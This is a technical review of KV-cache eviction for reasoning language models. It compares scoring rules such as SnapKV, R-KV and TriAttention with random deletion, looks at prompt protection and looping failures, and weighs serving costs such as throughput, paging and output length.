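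| Method | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500: prompt unprotected | Prompt kept | Phi-4-reasoning, GPQA-Diamond: prompt unprotected | Prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 | 44.2 | 66.7 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 65.5 |
| VaSE | 80.9 | 81.2 | 56.2 | 66.4 |
| Recency window | 24.6 | 84.3 | 32.3 | 65.8 |
| Random deletion | 45.9 | 87.4 | 43.4 | 67.8 |

Protecting about a hundred tokens of the prompt raises the recency window's accuracy on MATH-500 from 24.6 to 84.3 percent. With this change, it outscores all three scoring methods, even though it does not estimate which steps matter.

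Methods that had been losing more of the prompt gained more from protecting it. In logs of real runs without protection, a head under SnapKV kept 11 to 22 percent of the prompt, and protection raised SnapKV's score in every setting. A head under R-KV kept 26 to 67 percent, and protection never raised R-KV's score by more than 1.9 points. When every method keeps the prompt, SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE score within about 2 points of one another in both settings. Some of R-KV's wide lead over SnapKV in Cai and colleagues' tests may therefore be due to how much of the question each method kept.

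The researchers tested 27 combinations of scoring method, model and task with the prompt protected, and none scored above random deletion. On Qwen3-4B, all three scoring methods remained 4 to 6 points below random deletion on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, so choosing tokens by score seems to do some harm there. This may be because a scoring rule keeps choosing the same old tokens. Under VaSE, at least one head still held 37 percent of the tokens written 1,000 to 2,000 tokens earlier, compared with 78 percent under random deletion.

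### How a fact survives random deletion

Random deletion favours recent text, even though it computes no score, because a token has to survive a new draw every 64 steps. At a budget of 1,024, a token survives each draw with a probability of about 0.94, so about half the tokens from any part of the text are gone after some 700 further tokens. The rest disappear gradually, whereas a recency window drops every token beyond a fixed distance. In the four settings where the researchers ran both methods with the prompt kept, random deletion scored 1.1 to 3.1 points higher than the window.

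Older facts survive because the cache holds more than one copy. If each of n copies survives independently with probability p, the chance that at least one is left is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Qwen3-4B has eight key-value heads per layer, each with its own copy of every token. Each head held 19 percent of the tokens written 1,000 to 2,000 tokens earlier. The formula then gives an 81 percent chance that at least one of the eight heads held a given token, close to the 78 percent in the logs. When the model restates a result, the text also contains another copy of it.

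To see how a model uses copies of a fact in different heads, the researchers planted a made-up fact, such as "Let zq = 4729", in real MATH-500 traces and asked for the value 1,536 tokens later. They deleted the fact from every head except the ones they chose. Qwen3-4B gave the right value in 3 percent of traces when only the best head kept the fact, 1 percent when only the second-best did, and 60 percent when both did. Accuracy rose to 83 percent with three heads and 99 percent with all eight.

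The model can retrieve a fact even when the copies aren't readable sentences. When the researchers split the fact's tokens across heads so that no head held two neighbouring tokens, the model retrieved the fact in 33 percent of traces, compared with 39 percent for an intact sentence that took the same total space. SnapKV's practice of keeping neighbouring tokens together may therefore matter less for reasoning traces than it did for phone numbers in a prompt.

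On real problems, however, the extra copies in other heads were unnecessary. Qwen3-4B scored 87.1 percent on MATH-500 when every head kept the same random positions, compared with 87.4 percent when each head drew its own. The model had probably restated what it needed, so a copy remained in the text. The researchers infer this from their results and from Cai and colleagues' observations about repetition. They didn't measure how often a model needs a value it last stated more than a full budget of tokens earlier.

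### Facts stated once, and code

Random deletion fails when there is only one copy in the text and the model needs it much later. In another test, the trace announced a passcode once, and the question came 57 rounds of deletion later. At a budget of 1,024, a given head keeps a given token that long with a probability of about 3 percent. These are the shares of traces in which the model reproduced the passcode:

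| R-KV | VaSE | TriAttention | SnapKV | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83.6% | 34.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0% |

R-KV probably does well at finding the passcode because the passcode resembles nothing else in the cache and so escapes the redundancy penalty. This ability doesn't carry over to every memory task. R-KV failed early in the TriAttention researchers' simulated search, where the steps resemble one another. Finding the passcode also didn't correspond to high accuracy on ordinary problems, since TriAttention almost never found it but was still the strongest scoring method overall.

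Code is the only kind of task on which a scoring method beat random deletion at more than one model size. TriAttention led on LiveCodeBench by 2.3 points with Qwen3-14B and 2.8 with Qwen3-32B. Code prompts average 557 tokens, about six times the MATH-500 average, and the longest fill half of the 3,072-token budget before any deletion starts. Long prompts reduce the room for the trace equally under both methods, because both keep the prompt. The researchers suggest that programs may contain more passcode-like facts, such as a function name that the model defines once and uses much later, but they haven't tested this.

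### Which passages matter, and does attention find them?

Kolawole and Smith (2026), in *EPIKV*, first found which parts of a trace matter, then checked whether attention identifies them. They overwrote 32 tokens at a time with filler in traces with correct answers, and had the model write its answer again from the altered trace. If the answer changed, they labelled the overwritten tokens important.

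In one trace, the model counts the divisors of 196. Overwriting a window changed the answer for only 3 of the 62 windows. One of these contained the plan and two contained the conclusion. Overwriting the factorization did not change the answer. Unlike the resampling in Thought Anchors, this test leaves the later text in place, so it measures whether the model can still reach its answer without a passage it has already used. This is closer to eviction, although eviction removes many passages at once.

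The choice of filler affected the labels. The first filler, the end-of-text token, changed the answer in 17.6 percent of windows, while three other fillers changed it in 11 to 12 percent. About a third of the changes with the end-of-text token therefore came from the token's stop signal rather than from the missing content.

Kolawole and Smith then compared several signals with the labels from the first filler, using R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On MATH-500, the total attention a token had received, which is H2O's signal, had a rank correlation of 0.05 with importance. The size of the change in the model's internal vector from one token to the next had a correlation of 0.14 at layer 10 but −0.11 at layer 21, where larger changes tended to occur at less important tokens. The entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely attention is spread, had a correlation of 0.18.

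These figures suggest that accumulated attention is a weak signal, but they don't establish a better one. Kolawole and Smith give a standard error of about 0.11 on MATH-500, which is larger than the gap between 0.05 and 0.14, and 0.35 on AIME 2024. With a filler that doesn't signal a stop, the correlations for the internal vectors were two to four times smaller.

The eviction method EpiKV divides the trace into segments and limits how many tokens it keeps from each. An early version ranked tokens by changes in the internal vector. The final version returns to recent attention, ranking tokens by the attention they get from the latest eight tokens. It recalculates this attention for one layer every 128 steps, without slowing down the fast attention programs that most servers use.

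The table shows the percentage of 495 MATH-500 problems answered correctly in their reruns. Lag-KV ranks tokens by how much the numbers in their keys and values vary, and LongFlow multiplies attention by the size of the value vector.

| Method | Keeps whole prompt | Llama-8B, 512 | 1,024 | 4,096 | Qwen-7B, 512 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | yes | 69.9 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
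| EpiKV | yes | 66.5 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 66.1 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| EpiKV, early version | yes | 57.8 | 63.2 | 71.3 | 63.0 | 70.7 | 79.8 |
| RaaS | yes | 64.8 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 65.3 | 69.9 | 72.5 |
| Lag-KV | yes | 52.7 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 53.5 | 77.6 |
| H2O | no | 56.6 | 66.7 | 72.3 | 52.5 | 65.3 | 71.3 |
| R-KV | no | 45.1 | 60.2 | 72.5 | 30.1 | 60.0 | 73.9 |
| LongFlow | no | 44.0 | 62.4 | 72.1 | 33.1 | 58.4 | 72.9 |
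| ThinKV | no | 26.9 | 39.2 | 65.5 | 16.6 | 30.5 | 68.5 |

RaaS performs well, and ThinKV scores lowest at every budget. But RaaS is the only older attention-based rule in the table that keeps the whole prompt, which may explain part of its lead at small budgets. ThinKV's low scores are for Kolawole and Smith's own implementation, which protects only recent tokens from deletion. Their program also deletes the same tokens in every head, which puts R-KV at a disadvantage because it normally chooses tokens separately for each head.

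Prompt protection doesn't explain all the differences between methods. Lag-KV keeps the prompt and still trails RaaS by 12 points on the Llama model at a budget of 512. EpiKV's early version trails the final one by almost 9 points. So some ways of ranking tokens are clearly worse than others at small budgets. But the table doesn't include random deletion, so we can't tell whether RaaS and EpiKV choose tokens well or the other methods choose badly. The results in *Random Attention* are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

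### Loops and wrong answers

Kolawole and Smith also split each method's errors into two kinds. Either the model stopped and gave a wrong answer, or it was still writing when it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, usually because it had fallen into a loop. The counts are for a budget of 1,024 and the same 495 problems.

| Method | Llama-8B, reached limit | Llama-8B, wrong answer | Qwen-7B, reached limit | Qwen-7B, wrong answer |
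|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 89 | 60 | 55 | 49 |
| EpiKV | 91 | 56 | 73 | 50 |
| EpiKV, early version | 122 | 60 | 93 | 52 |
| RaaS | 87 | 62 | 99 | 50 |
| H2O | 97 | 68 | 124 | 48 |
| ThinKV | 158 | 143 | 191 | 153 |

Except under ThinKV, the number of runs that finish with a wrong answer hardly changes. Nearly all the extra errors are runs that never finish. For example, one problem is to find the smallest multiple of 30 written with only the digits 0 and 2. Under EpiKV's early version, the model reaches the right answer, 2220, but then repeats "which is 2220" 279 times and writes the digit 2 until it hits the token limit. Under the final version, it checks the answer and stops after 3,505 tokens.

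Some of the unfinished runs needed only a higher limit to finish. When Kolawole and Smith doubled the limit for 100 problems, 5 of the 23 unfinished runs under the early version finished, as did 6 of the 16 under the final version. Accuracy rose by 2 and 3 points, respectively.

The set of problems a model solves can also change a lot while its score stays similar. On the Llama model, RaaS and the full cache each made 149 errors, but each solved 42 problems that the other missed. In about three quarters of these cases, the failed run had reached the length limit. Looping thus depends partly on chance, and a small change to the cache can start or stop it.

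Keeping more tokens didn't reliably help. EpiKV's early version often leaves part of its budget unused. When Kolawole and Smith filled that space with the next-best tokens by the same score, unfinished runs on the Llama model rose from 23 to 38 out of 100 at a budget of 1,024, and accuracy fell from 66 to 62 percent. Each token's score is fixed when the model generates it, so the extra tokens may no longer be useful. Filling the space with tokens chosen by recent attention instead raised accuracy to 76 percent.

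### Do large values need protection?

A token with a small attention weight can still contribute a lot to a head's output if its value vector is large. A rule based only on attention or keys would not account for this.

*Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* tested whether the choice of tokens matters by deleting those with the largest values. With a budget of 512 tokens, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 14.3 percent, 38.9 points lower than with random deletion at the same budget. The model looped and wrote ungrammatical sentences. Reserving 16 places for large values raised SnapKV's accuracy from 64.3 to 73.3 percent, and reserving 256 raised it to 80.5 percent. With the full cache, accuracy was 88.4 percent.

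SnapKV's accuracy also rose from 64.3 to 70.9 percent when it randomly sampled which tokens to keep, weighted by attention, instead of always keeping the highest-scoring ones. Sampling gives low-attention tokens some chance of staying in the cache until they become relevant.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AvoKV-E*, argue more generally for scoring values. They removed single cache entries and measured how much the model's later predictions changed. Harmful removals were 2.4 times as common among entries with little attention and large values. Some other entries received strong attention only later, so a scoring rule applied too early may delete them.

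Their method first protects the newest tokens, then ranks the older ones by attention p, similarity to other keys r, and value size b. Each is a percentile from 0 to 1 among the current candidates:

score = 0.1p − 0.9r + 0.05b

The value term is separate from attention, so a large value can keep a token in the cache even if it receives no attention. But the term has little weight, since moving from the smallest value in the cache to the largest adds only 0.05 to the score, as much as a drop of less than 6 percentile points in similarity. The formula is still mostly R-KV's. Yu and colleagues found that it matched or beat R-KV, LazyEviction and their own version of ThinKV on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, especially with small caches. That comparison didn't include random deletion.

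Other results suggest that large values need little special protection in practice. When Kolawole and Smith reserved space for the eight largest in the early version of EpiKV, accuracy stayed at 66 percent and unfinished runs rose from 23 to 25. In *Random Attention*, VaSE's lead over SnapKV on Qwen3-4B largely disappeared once both kept the prompt. VaSE and SnapKV then scored 81.2 and 82.9 percent on MATH-500, 57.5 and 55.6 on AIME, and 73.2 and 72.8 on LiveCodeBench. When the prompt was not protected, VaSE kept more of the question than SnapKV did, which probably explains much of its advantage.

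Deleting all the largest values is clearly harmful, but a rule may not need to identify them. Random deletion removes them only as often as any other token, and enough of them seem to survive.

### Two studies that disagree

Two other studies seem to contradict these findings. Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), in *Hold Onto That Thought*, tested eviction rules on eight reasoning benchmarks and concluded that attention is the best guide to which tokens a reasoning model should keep. A version of SnapKV that repeats its selection during the answer clearly performed best, followed by H2O. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K and a budget of 512 tokens, SnapKV scored 72 percent, H2O 61, StreamingLLM 56 and R-KV 17, compared with 70 for the full cache.

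Yuan, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thoughts Need HBM*, concluded that evicting tokens from the cache is itself the problem. With half the cache deleted, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 71.0 to 2.5 percent on GSM8K and from 31.5 percent to zero on MATH-500. Choosing tokens by attention beat random choice by 4 to 10 points, but accuracy collapsed with both methods. They propose moving most of the cache from HBM, the fast memory on the chip, to the computer's ordinary memory and fetching it back when needed.

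The studies differ in several ways that could affect the results:

| Study | Methods that always keep the whole prompt | Budgets | Decoding | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random Attention* | random deletion, TriAttention; the others in some tests | 1,024–4,096 | sampled | 32,768 |
| Kolawole and Smith, MATH-500 | EpiKV, RaaS, Lag-KV | 512–4,096 | greedy | 8,192 |
| Liu and colleagues | not StreamingLLM, which keeps four opening tokens | 128–512 | greedy | 2,048 |
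| Yuan and colleagues | their own method | 128–1,024 | greedy | 2,048 |

(With greedy decoding, the model always writes the most likely next token.)

Prompt protection has the strongest evidence as an explanation, because *Random Attention* varied it while holding everything else fixed. The paper attributes the weak random baselines in both studies to lost prompts. In Liu and colleagues' study, the closest thing to a random baseline is StreamingLLM, whose four protected tokens don't cover the question. Its score on GSM8K rises from 6 percent at a budget of 128 to 56 percent at 512, as the recent window grows to cover more of the text. But a lost prompt can't easily explain R-KV's low scores, since R-KV gained almost nothing from protecting the prompt.

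Position numbering may matter even more. After deleting tokens, a program can leave the others at their original positions or renumber them without gaps. Renumbering changes the distances between tokens, which the model's position encoding relies on. Kolawole and Smith ran H2O both ways with the Llama model on 100 MATH-500 problems, although on different machines. With original positions, it solved 61 percent at a budget of 512 and 72 percent at 1,024, compared with 1 and 5 percent after renumbering. Every renumbered run hit the length limit at 512, and most ended without writing anything at 1,024.

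Yuan and colleagues report similarly low scores for H2O on GSM8K, with 8 percent at a budget of 512 and 30 percent at 1,024. Their R-KV scored 6 and 32 percent. The average trace was only 1,422 tokens long, so a budget of 1,024 covers most of it. Kolawole and Smith got 65.3 percent from H2O on harder problems with the same model at that budget. Budget size therefore can't explain the low scores. Renumbering would produce something like them, but this explanation is a guess based on the pattern of scores.

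The paper's own method, as printed, deletes a set share of the older tokens every 64 steps, so the losses add up. At a setting of 10 percent, a trace of 1,422 tokens would end with only about 650 in either kind of memory. Yet the model solved 66.0 percent of 200 GSM8K problems at that setting. If this reading of the method is correct, the model can do without more than half of the trace as long as the program keeps the prompt and deletes gradually. The figures may be unreliable, because two of the paper's tables give 62 and 34 percent for what appears to be the same setting on 50 problems.

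The length limit mainly affects Liu and colleagues' results. With a full cache, R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 46 percent of their MATH-500 sample within 2,048 tokens, while Kolawole and Smith measured 69.9 percent with a limit four times as high. A low limit penalises any method that makes the model write more. In the *Random Attention* tests, R-KV lengthened Qwen3-4B's average MATH-500 output from 5,300 to 9,100 tokens. This could explain much of R-KV's poor results, but it could hardly explain a fall to 2 percent on MATH-500 at a budget of 512, where Kolawole and Smith got 45.1 percent.

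The effect of sampling is harder to judge, because none of these studies varied it on its own. Greedy decoding probably makes loops more common, since a model that always takes the most likely token has no randomness to break a repetition. Rules that prevent loops would then look better under greedy decoding than in normal use.

None of this explains SnapKV's strong results in Liu and colleagues' tests. With the Llama model, it scored 72, 72, 74 and 72 percent on GSM8K at budgets of 128, 256, 384 and 512. Accuracy varied more with cache size for every other eviction method they tested, and in other researchers' tests SnapKV loses accuracy at much larger budgets. Something in Liu and colleagues' version of SnapKV other than the ranking may be preserving the information. They argue that attention-based rules keep more of the critical words and numbers. But at a budget of 128, SnapKV and KNorm,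 a rule based on key size, both kept 68.11 percent of them, yet SnapKV scored 72 percent and KNorm scored zero.

### What attention analysis can still add

Differences in protocol can explain most of the disagreement, and the comparison with matched prompts is the better guide to whether ranking matters. In that comparison, ranking adds little on most of the tasks tested. Even so, milestones may well attract attention and then lose it, as Hu and colleagues observed. But a model that is using a result tends to restate it, so the cache usually holds a recent copy whether or not a rule identifies the milestone.

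Repetition in the traces therefore explains why deletion works at all. R-KV removes the copies that random deletion relies on. Studying how traces repeat themselves is still useful for understanding compression, even if scores based on that repetition don't improve accuracy.

The null result covers fewer rules than its wording suggests. *Random Attention* tested four scoring methods, but not RaaS, LazyEviction, ThinKV, EpiKV or any rule that trains a scorer for each model. RaaS and EpiKV would be the most informative to add because both keep the prompt and do well at small budgets. All four models in the study share keys and values among groups of query heads, and the prompts were at most a few thousand tokens long.

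Ranking tokens can help most where text doesn't repeat. A model working as an agent may read a file name or an access code once and need it thousands of tokens later, so random deletion is a poor choice there. The researchers suggest reserving a few places in each head's cache for tokens picked by a score that takes little compute and filling the rest at random, but they haven't tested this combination.

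## Savings measured in serving systems

Random deletion kept about as much accuracy as the best scoring rule tested against it, so the cost of running each method matters a good deal. An operator pays for a chip by the hour, so each token costs the hourly price divided by the number of tokens the chip generates per hour. A smaller cache lowers this cost mainly by letting one chip process more requests at once.

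### More requests on one chip

Ramachandran and colleagues tested ThinKV with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on an 80 GB A100 chip, with every request writing 32,000 tokens. With a full cache, the chip had room for 13 requests and produced 297.5 tokens per second in total. With ThinKV and a cache budget of 2,048 tokens, it had room for 290 requests and produced 4,688 tokens per second, 15.8 times as many. Each request slowed from about 23 tokens per second to 16, so a single answer would take about 34 minutes instead of 24. Total output still rose because the chip was working on 22 times as many requests at once.

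The gain is much smaller when the number of requests stays the same. With GPT-OSS-20B and eight requests at a time, ThinKV had 1.51 times the throughput of the full cache, because the chip fetched a smaller cache at every step. With a single request, fetching the model's weights takes most of the time, and none of the tested methods was more than marginally faster than the full cache.

Adding requests also stops helping at some point. *Random Attention* reports that, under random deletion with a budget of 2,048, one decoding step of Qwen3-4B took about 9.5 milliseconds plus 0.415 milliseconds for each request. With n requests, the throughput in tokens per second is therefore

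1,000 · n / (9.5 + 0.415n)

This gives 2,044 for 128 requests and 2,186 for 224, both close to the measured values. The result can never exceed 2,410. Beyond 128 requests, freeing more memory would hardly make this model cheaper to run.

For a single user, memory matters most when the cache no longer fits on the chip. In *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of Qwen3-32B, which runs out of memory after about 24,000 tokens with 4-bit weights on a 24 GB chip. For longer traces, compression determines whether the user gets an answer.

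### What the multiples compare

Some serving programs reserve enough memory at the start for the longest output a request might produce. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), this wastes 60 to 80 percent of the cache memory. Paging, which vLLM introduced, allocates small blocks as a trace grows and wastes less than 4 percent. It makes room for more requests without deleting any cached data, so the further gain from compression is smaller.

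*Random Attention* measures throughput with and without paging. For Qwen3-14B with outputs of 32,000 tokens, random deletion had 8.8 times the full cache's throughput without paging, but only 1.97 times with paging in vLLM. Moving to vLLM raised the full cache's throughput from 164 to 925 tokens per second and random deletion's from 1,436 to 1,819. The two tests also used different budgets and numbers of requests, so paging may not explain the whole difference.

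ThinKV's full-cache baseline of 13 requests is about the number that fit in memory when each request reserves space for all 32,000 tokens from the start. The multiple of 15.8 would probably be much smaller against a paged full cache.

The throughput gain also depends on the cache budget. *TriAttention* lists gains of 6.3, 2.5 and 1.9 times over the full cache next to three different benchmarks, but these come from the same throughput test with only the budget changed, from 1,024 to 3,072 to 4,096 tokens. The paper also reports 85 percent higher throughput than R-KV, but this compares TriAttention at a budget of 1,024 tokens with R-KV at 2,048, budgets chosen because they gave similar accuracy. When both had a budget of 1,024, TriAttention was only 4 percent faster.

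Output length matters even more, since compression can make serving slower when outputs are short. *Random Attention* tested throughput in vLLM on one H200 chip, and the table shows the results as multiples of the full cache's throughput. Outputs had a fixed length, and both methods had a budget of 2,048.

| Model | 32K outputs, TriAttention | 32K outputs, random deletion | 8K outputs, TriAttention | 8K outputs, random deletion |
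|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.15 | 1.58 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.55 | 2.23 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.41 | 1.97 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.02 | 2.67 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

(Phi-4-reasoning wrote 31,500 tokens in the long test, because its context holds only 32,000 including the prompt.)

At 8,000 tokens, the chip's arithmetic limits throughput before its memory does, so compressing the cache adds work without raising throughput. Compression does better on the larger models because their weights leave less memory for the cache and each token's entries take more space. The compressed methods' throughput deficit is partly due to the test, which capped the number of simultaneous requests for them but not for the full cache.

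The researchers needed the cap because of a fault in the program that adds TriAttention to vLLM. When vLLM runs short of memory, it pauses some requests and later resumes them. The program loses track of its blocks when this happens, and the whole server crashes. An operator under heavy load would have to fix this first.

### Attention weights that never reach memory

Programs such as FlashAttention get much of their speed from never writing out the attention weights. RaaS scores whole pages because of this obstacle, which also affects other eviction rules.

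How much this matters depends on the rule. H2O needs the attention weights from every step, so its original implementation does not use FlashAttention, as Mao and colleagues point out. SnapKV and R-KV need only the attention weights from the latest few tokens, which a system can recompute just before it deletes anything. TriAttention, which Mao and colleagues developed, needs none. They therefore have an interest in stressing this problem, but *PagedEviction* (2025), from another project, makes the same point.

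### Gaps in paged memory

Paging creates a second obstacle. A vLLM block holds the entries of about 16 tokens, and the system can give it to another request only when it is empty. Mao and colleagues describe a 16,000-token cache from which a rule deletes 14,400 tokens. The remaining 1,600 are scattered over about 1,000 blocks, and the researchers say almost every block still holds at least one.

That is somewhat overstated. If each token has a 10 percent chance of being kept, independently of the others, the chance that a 16-token block is empty is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 percent, so deleting 90 percent of the tokens would free less than a fifth of the memory. More blocks would be empty if the kept tokens were clustered together.

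Memory is also harder to free when a rule chooses different tokens for each head. According to an answer on vLLM's forum, *Sparse attention (e.g., H2O)*, standard vLLM manages blocks for all heads together, so a token's space becomes free only when every head has dropped it. *KV-Compress* (2024) avoids this by modifying paging so that each head can keep a different number of tokens.

There are several ways to close the gaps:

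- PagedEviction removes tokens block by block. This frees memory immediately, but a block may contain both useful and useless tokens.
- TriAttention can move all the surviving tokens forward until the last blocks are empty. In an example from Mao and colleagues with six blocks of four tokens, this takes 18 copies to free one block.
- TriAttention can also move only the newest survivors into the gaps. This frees the same block with three copies, but the program must then keep track of each token's original position.
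- ThinKV leaves the survivors where they are and writes new tokens over the deleted ones. The order in memory doesn't affect the result, because attention is a weighted sum and each key already encodes its position.

In Ramachandran and colleagues' version of R-KV, choosing and moving tokens took a third of the time spent on each layer. But that version deleted tokens in 83 percent of decoding steps, while the original design does so once every 128 tokens. In *Random Attention*, where R-KV ran every 64 tokens on a single request, the same work took about 1 percent of decoding time.

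Part of ThinKV's 5.8-fold lead over R-KV also came from quantization. With quantization off and both methods serving 256 requests, ThinKV was about three times as fast as R-KV. It was 1.5 times as fast as a version of R-KV that moved tokens while the chip did other work.

Eviction can also interfere with prefix caching, which stores the cache of a shared prompt once and reuses it across requests. Nvidia's *Sparse Attention*, part of the documentation for its serving program TensorRT-LLM, describes the two as generally incompatible, because eviction changes the stored blocks differently for each request. The vLLM tests in *Random Attention* ran with prefix caching off. An operator whose requests all begin with the same long instructions would have to weigh the savings from eviction against the loss of prefix caching.

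### Waiting for the scoring pass

In the vLLM table above, random deletion had 32 to 43 percent higher throughput than TriAttention on long outputs, although both kept equally large caches and ran on the same attention code. The researchers added random deletion to TriAttention's own vLLM program by replacing a single function, so the comparison is a good measure of how much scoring reduces throughput.

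Scoring a single layer seems to take little time. One round of deletion took 0.3 milliseconds with random choice and about 1.5 with TriAttention, and for a single request the two methods finished within about 1 percent of each other. The difference grows when many requests share a chip. With 128 requests, each compressed after every 64 of its tokens, the system compresses about two requests per decoding step. It does this between steps, which delays all the other requests.

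On Qwen3-14B, the run with TriAttention took 910 seconds longer than the run with random deletion, or 15 milliseconds for each of about 61,600 compressions of the whole batch. Much of the delay comes from how the program schedules the work, and the researchers expect that computing the scores in the background could be considerably faster. TriAttention would still have to compute the scores, which did not improve accuracy on most tasks.

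### Longer outputs use up the saving

Throughput is measured in tokens per second, although users pay for answers. If compression makes a model write 40 percent more tokens per problem, the chip has to generate 40 percent more tokens per second to finish the same number of problems in the same time.

In *AbridgeKV*, Cai and colleagues (not the group behind R-KV) measured this on 446 competition problems, with eight attempts at each and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained on solutions to mathematics problems.

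| Method | Problems solved | Average tokens | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 43.8% | 13,162 | 3.4% |
| R-KV, budget 4,096 | 42.6% | 18,428 | 31.7% |
| R-KV, budget 2,048 | 35.6% | 22,230 | 55.8% |
| AbridgeKV | 43.0% | 13,257 | 3.2% |

At the larger budget, R-KV's accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the full cache's, but the model generated 40 percent more text, and 69 percent more at the smaller budget. Measuring accuracy alone would leave out this increase. On a busy H100 chip running vLLM, R-KV took longer than the full cache to finish a problem.

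That timing probably puts R-KV at a disadvantage. To fit paged memory, every head had to keep the same tokens, and the program compressed every 64 tokens instead of every 128, delaying the next step each time. The program's speed doesn't affect the token counts, but making every head keep the same tokens may have raised them.

In *Random Attention*, R-KV lengthened the average output by 15 percent with Phi-4-reasoning and by about 35 percent with the three Qwen3 models. Random deletion lengthened it by 9 to 27 percent. Some of the extra text comes from loops, which also cause many of the wrong answers. These results conflict with Ramachandran and colleagues' statement that eviction, unlike quantization, doesn't lengthen the output.

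Dividing the throughput gain by the growth in output gives the gain in finished attempts. To get the cost per solved problem, accuracy has to be included as well. Relative to the full cache, the cost is

cost = growth in output / (throughput gain × share of accuracy kept)

In *Random Attention*'s tests on Qwen3-4B, random deletion multiplied throughput by 1.58 and output length by 1.15, so the chip finished about 1.37 times as many attempts in the same time as it did with the full cache. Random deletion kept 94 percent of the full cache's accuracy, so each correct answer took 1.15 / (1.58 × 0.94), or about 0.77, times as much chip time. TriAttention multiplied throughput by 1.15 and output length by 1.21, and it kept 93 percent of the accuracy, so each correct answer took 1.21 / (1.15 × 0.93), or about 1.13, times as much chip time as with the full cache.

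The serving time per solved problem is therefore 23 percent lower with random deletion and 13 percent higher with TriAttention. Both results probably make compression look better than it is. The throughput figures come from outputs of 32,000 tokens, but the model wrote 12,000 to 15,000 on average in the accuracy tests, and the throughput gain shrinks as outputs get shorter. The budgets in the two kinds of test also differed. On Qwen3-32B, the same calculation gives a clear saving for both methods.

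### Training the model to use a smaller cache

Cai and colleagues argue that eviction lengthens outputs because the model has never learned to work with missing entries. Their own method, AbridgeKV, trains the model to compress its trace as it writes:

1. The model writes a block of 512 tokens with ordinary cache entries.
2. The program then runs a set of pause tokens through the model. These are extra inputs that produce no text. They attend to the whole block, and their keys and values become a summary of it.
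3. The program frees the block's original entries, and later tokens attend to the summary instead.

AbridgeKV trains the model with ordinary next-token prediction. Later tokens can attend to earlier blocks only through their summaries, so the model learns to store in the summaries what it will need later. The prompt always stays in the cache. Because AbridgeKV frees whole blocks, it also avoids scattered gaps in paged memory.

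A summary has an average of 128 entries per layer, a quarter of the block. Each pause token takes a position inside the block it replaces, whereas earlier methods put such tokens after the text they summarize. When Cai and colleagues put the tokens after the text, the share of problems the model solved fell by 6.2 percentage points.

They also gave some layers more entries than others. To choose these layers, they halved the entries of one layer at a time in a trained model and measured how much worse it predicted text. The six most sensitive layers got 256 entries per block, the twelve least sensitive got 64, and the rest kept 128. This raised the score from 41.5 to 43.0 percent without using more memory.

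Dividing entries among layers based on attention patterns in the uncompressed model scored only 41.1 percent. This gave more entries to early layers, which the direct test had shown needed fewer. Observing attention worked less well than measuring the effect of a cut, much as it did for single tokens in Kolawole and Smith's tests.

In vLLM, AbridgeKV made each request's cache 3.5 times smaller than the full cache. With 8 GB set aside for the cache, a chip could hold 22 requests instead of 6. Throughput was 1.05 times the full cache's with one request, 1.38 times with 8 and 2.43 times with 32. When the researchers ran 512 requests at the output lengths the models actually produced, AbridgeKV finished problems 3.2 times as fast. This figure is more convincing than most of the larger ones because it was measured against a paged baseline and accounts for output length.

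LightThinker, an earlier trained method that summarizes each paragraph in about ten entries, lost 10.5 percentage points when Cai and colleagues trained it on the same data. It was also slower than AbridgeKV because it compressed about ten times as often.

AbridgeKV has drawbacks that eviction doesn't. It needs training on about 2 billion tokens, and nobody has yet tried it on a finished reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Nearly all the tests were in mathematics. The cache still grows with the trace, at about a quarter of the usual rate. The summaries also lose details. When the researchers planted a four-digit number in a trace and asked for it later, the model recalled it 73 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the full-cache model.

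### What providers use

As of late 2026, no provider appears to have said publicly that it deletes parts of reasoning traces by attention in production. This is weak evidence about the largest AI companies, which publish little about how they run their models. The public documentation mostly describes other ways of saving memory or time:

| Method | What happens to earlier tokens | Needs a specially trained model | Public evidence of use |
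|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized cache | All stay, with less precise numbers | No | Cloudflare; option in TensorRT-LLM |
| Sliding window | Some layers keep only the latest | Usually | Option in TensorRT-LLM |
| Latent attention | All stay, as smaller vectors | Yes | DeepSeek's models |
| Trained sparse attention | All stay, but the model reads only some | Yes | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Eviction from the prompt | Some disappear before the answer starts | No | Option in TensorRT-LLM; probably Cloudflare in 2024 |
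| Eviction from the trace | Most disappear during the answer | No | Research add-ons for vLLM and SGLang |

The closest case to production use of attention-based eviction is from September 2024, when Rehg and Kipp's *Making Workers AI faster and more efficient* announced cache compression for Cloudflare's AI service. The method was probably KV-Compress, which is based on SnapKV and has an author also named Rehg. SnapKV compresses the prompt, so this use would differ from deleting a model's reasoning as the model writes it. It is unclear whether Cloudflare still uses the method.

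For the large Kimi and GLM models, Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes a quantized cache instead. According to arpitbhayani.me's *Cloudflare increases LLM concurrency through precision reduction without quality loss*, the chip ran out of memory at 32 simultaneous requests with 16-bit numbers but could handle 64 with 8-bit numbers. Peak throughput rose by 41 percent, and benchmark scores stayed within a point. Quantization thus halves the cache without deleting tokens, which avoids the gaps and scoring that slow eviction down.

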